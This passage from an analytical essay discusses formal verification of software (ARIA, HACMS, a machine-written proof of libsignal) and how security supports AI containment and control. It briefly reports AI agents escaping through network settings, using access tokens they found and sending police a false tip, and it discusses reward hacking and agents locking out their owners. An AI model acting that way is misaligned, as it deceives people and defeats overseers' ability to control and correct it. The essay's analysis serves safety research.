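ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity because AI has become so good at finding software flaws. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could exploit the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

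Repairs take longer. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a standing backlog of known patches that have not been applied, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws. Suppose AI tools report 100 flaws a month in a widely used program, and its maintainers can fix 60. After a year, 480 known flaws remain open. If the maintainers then double their rate to 120 a month, they need another two years to clear the backlog, and their users still have to install the updates.

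A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. If a program provably never misuses memory, an attacker's AI will find no memory errors, however long it searches. Ammann adds that AI tools that find bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while verified software favors defenders.

ARIA makes a more general claim about what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to code. Such an attack works by making the code do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify everything the code is allowed to do, and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behavior to exploit. ARIA concludes that this kind of conflict fundamentally favors defenders, and that attackers have the advantage today only because of the way people build software.

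The argument is sound if the specification is right, but it leaves out many kinds of attack. ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with the supply chain or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, which comes to several trillion pounds a year worldwide. Even perfect code everywhere would leave well over half of the damage, and attackers who could no longer exploit code would probably put more effort into the other methods. HACMS at least showed that isolation can limit the harm from one such attack, in which a camera had malware on it.

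ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks, which is why it pays for a red team. An attacker can also target layers of the system that the proof doesn't cover. If engineers verify only a program's source code, the compiler can still introduce an error, and the processor can still behave in ways the proof doesn't account for. Each layer that engineers add to the proof leaves fewer places to attack. For many processors, though, the only description of the instructions' behavior is a prose manual hundreds of pages long, which is too ambiguous to use in a proof.

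### A proof about Signal

A result from Google, outside ARIA's program, suggests that AI can now handle some of this. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved key security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after a theft, once the two sides establish new keys.

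The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 13 times the 480,000 or so in the proof of seL4, although lines in different proof languages are only roughly comparable. The agents' proof covers the machine code, the instructions the processor carries out, so a compiler error can't undermine it.

The Signal proof also covers code that nobody had rewritten to make it easier to verify. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing programs. Verifying an existing program requires working out from old code and documents what the program is supposed to do, whereas programmers who know they will need a proof can make choices that simplify the proof. Following that advice would mean rewriting much of the world's important software. The Signal proof suggests that AI could make some of that rewriting unnecessary.

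The procedure works much like a gatekeeper. A person guides one agent as it writes the specification, other agents search for proofs on their own, and a small program checks the results. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

Even with a perfect specification, the result covers the secrecy and origin of messages, not their content. If an AI agent sent the police a false tip over Signal, the tip would still arrive encrypted and intact.

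### What security can do for alignment

In the discussion that followed Ammann's defense of guaranteed-safe AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that improving software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". He later clarified that it can be part of one.

Another participant argued that security and AI safety are inseparable, because a developer's alignment work is of little use if somebody steals the model. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model and retrain it for other purposes, so a hostile state could steal a system that was safe enough to help with alignment research and make it dangerous. The participant thought that the leading laboratories were nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Verified software would block many of the ways to reach the weights remotely, but it wouldn't stop theft by an employee who has permission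 to read them.

Security also helps researchers contain a model that may be hostile while they study it. A partition like the one in HACMS would prevent the model from escaping through a kernel bug. This is useful for AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if its alignment has failed.

The incidents described earlier suggest that verified code would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's agent escaped through a weakness in the network settings, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip through a public form that worked as designed. Judging by the published accounts, none of these incidents depended on the kind of programming error that HACMS eliminated, and the first involved the kind of configuration problem that ARIA excludes from "pure cyber".

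Proof could still help with some of these failures. Engineers could prove that a set of network rules allows no route from the training machines to the internet, and repeat the proof whenever somebody changes the rules. The incidents may also make verified code look less valuable than it is, because an agent doesn't need to find a software flaw when the settings already let it through. If developers fix their settings, the code will face a much harder test from a model that can find 27-year-old flaws in OpenBSD.

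If an agent escapes, secure infrastructure limits what it can damage. A power grid with verified controls is safer from both a misaligned AI system and a criminal using an obedient one. Those limits may give people time to respond, but they don't change the agent's goals.

Dalrymple sees a more direct connection through training. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the task properly (reward hacking). A proof checker is harder to fool because the program has to be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that frontier developers will use them to train their next models. This might reduce one kind of cheating, but a model could still exploit a weak specification, such as the one that let a program return an empty list when asked for the elements two lists have in common. It is also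 unclear whether a model that learned to write honest proofs would be as honest on tasks that no proof checker can grade. The same training would also make the models more capable.

Strong security can also work against the people who are supposed to be in charge, because it protects whoever holds the credentials. If an agent obtained the only valid keys to a system like the HACMS quadcopter, the system's owners couldn't break back in, for the same reason the red team couldn't. Designers would need to include a way for people to revoke an agent's keys, and they would also need to prove that the agent can't block it.

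Hatfield-Dodds is right that none of this makes an agent's aims better. A well-secured laboratory could contain an agent that behaves well only because it has no opportunity to misbehave, and each new permission would give it one. Security is most valuable while people keep the agent's permissions narrow and use the time to work on alignment. It is much less useful to a company that wants to give the agent access to its email, code and bank account now.

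### Who pays for work on an agent's aims

HACMS, Assured Autonomy, ANSR and CLARA mostly address security and assurance, not alignment. Their stated goals concern what a system does and whether people can check its results, rather than whether a general model has acquired unintended goals or is deceiving its overseers. The four programs account for only a small part of defense agencies' AI spending, so they don't show how much those agencies invest in alignment elsewhere.

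DARPA also had a commercial aim for HACMS. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would require proofs of correctness in their contracts. Companies would then have to acquire the skills to produce them, and could use those skills for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. A similar requirement for AI agents would probably do more for their containment than for their alignment, because agencies can require proofs only of properties that someone has managed to specify.

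ARIA has funded some work closer to alignment. Its *Funded projects* page lists a grant for Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning-theoretic AI safety, which approaches alignment as a mathematical problem. That project is now closed, possibly because it reached its planned end. An Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate, is still active.
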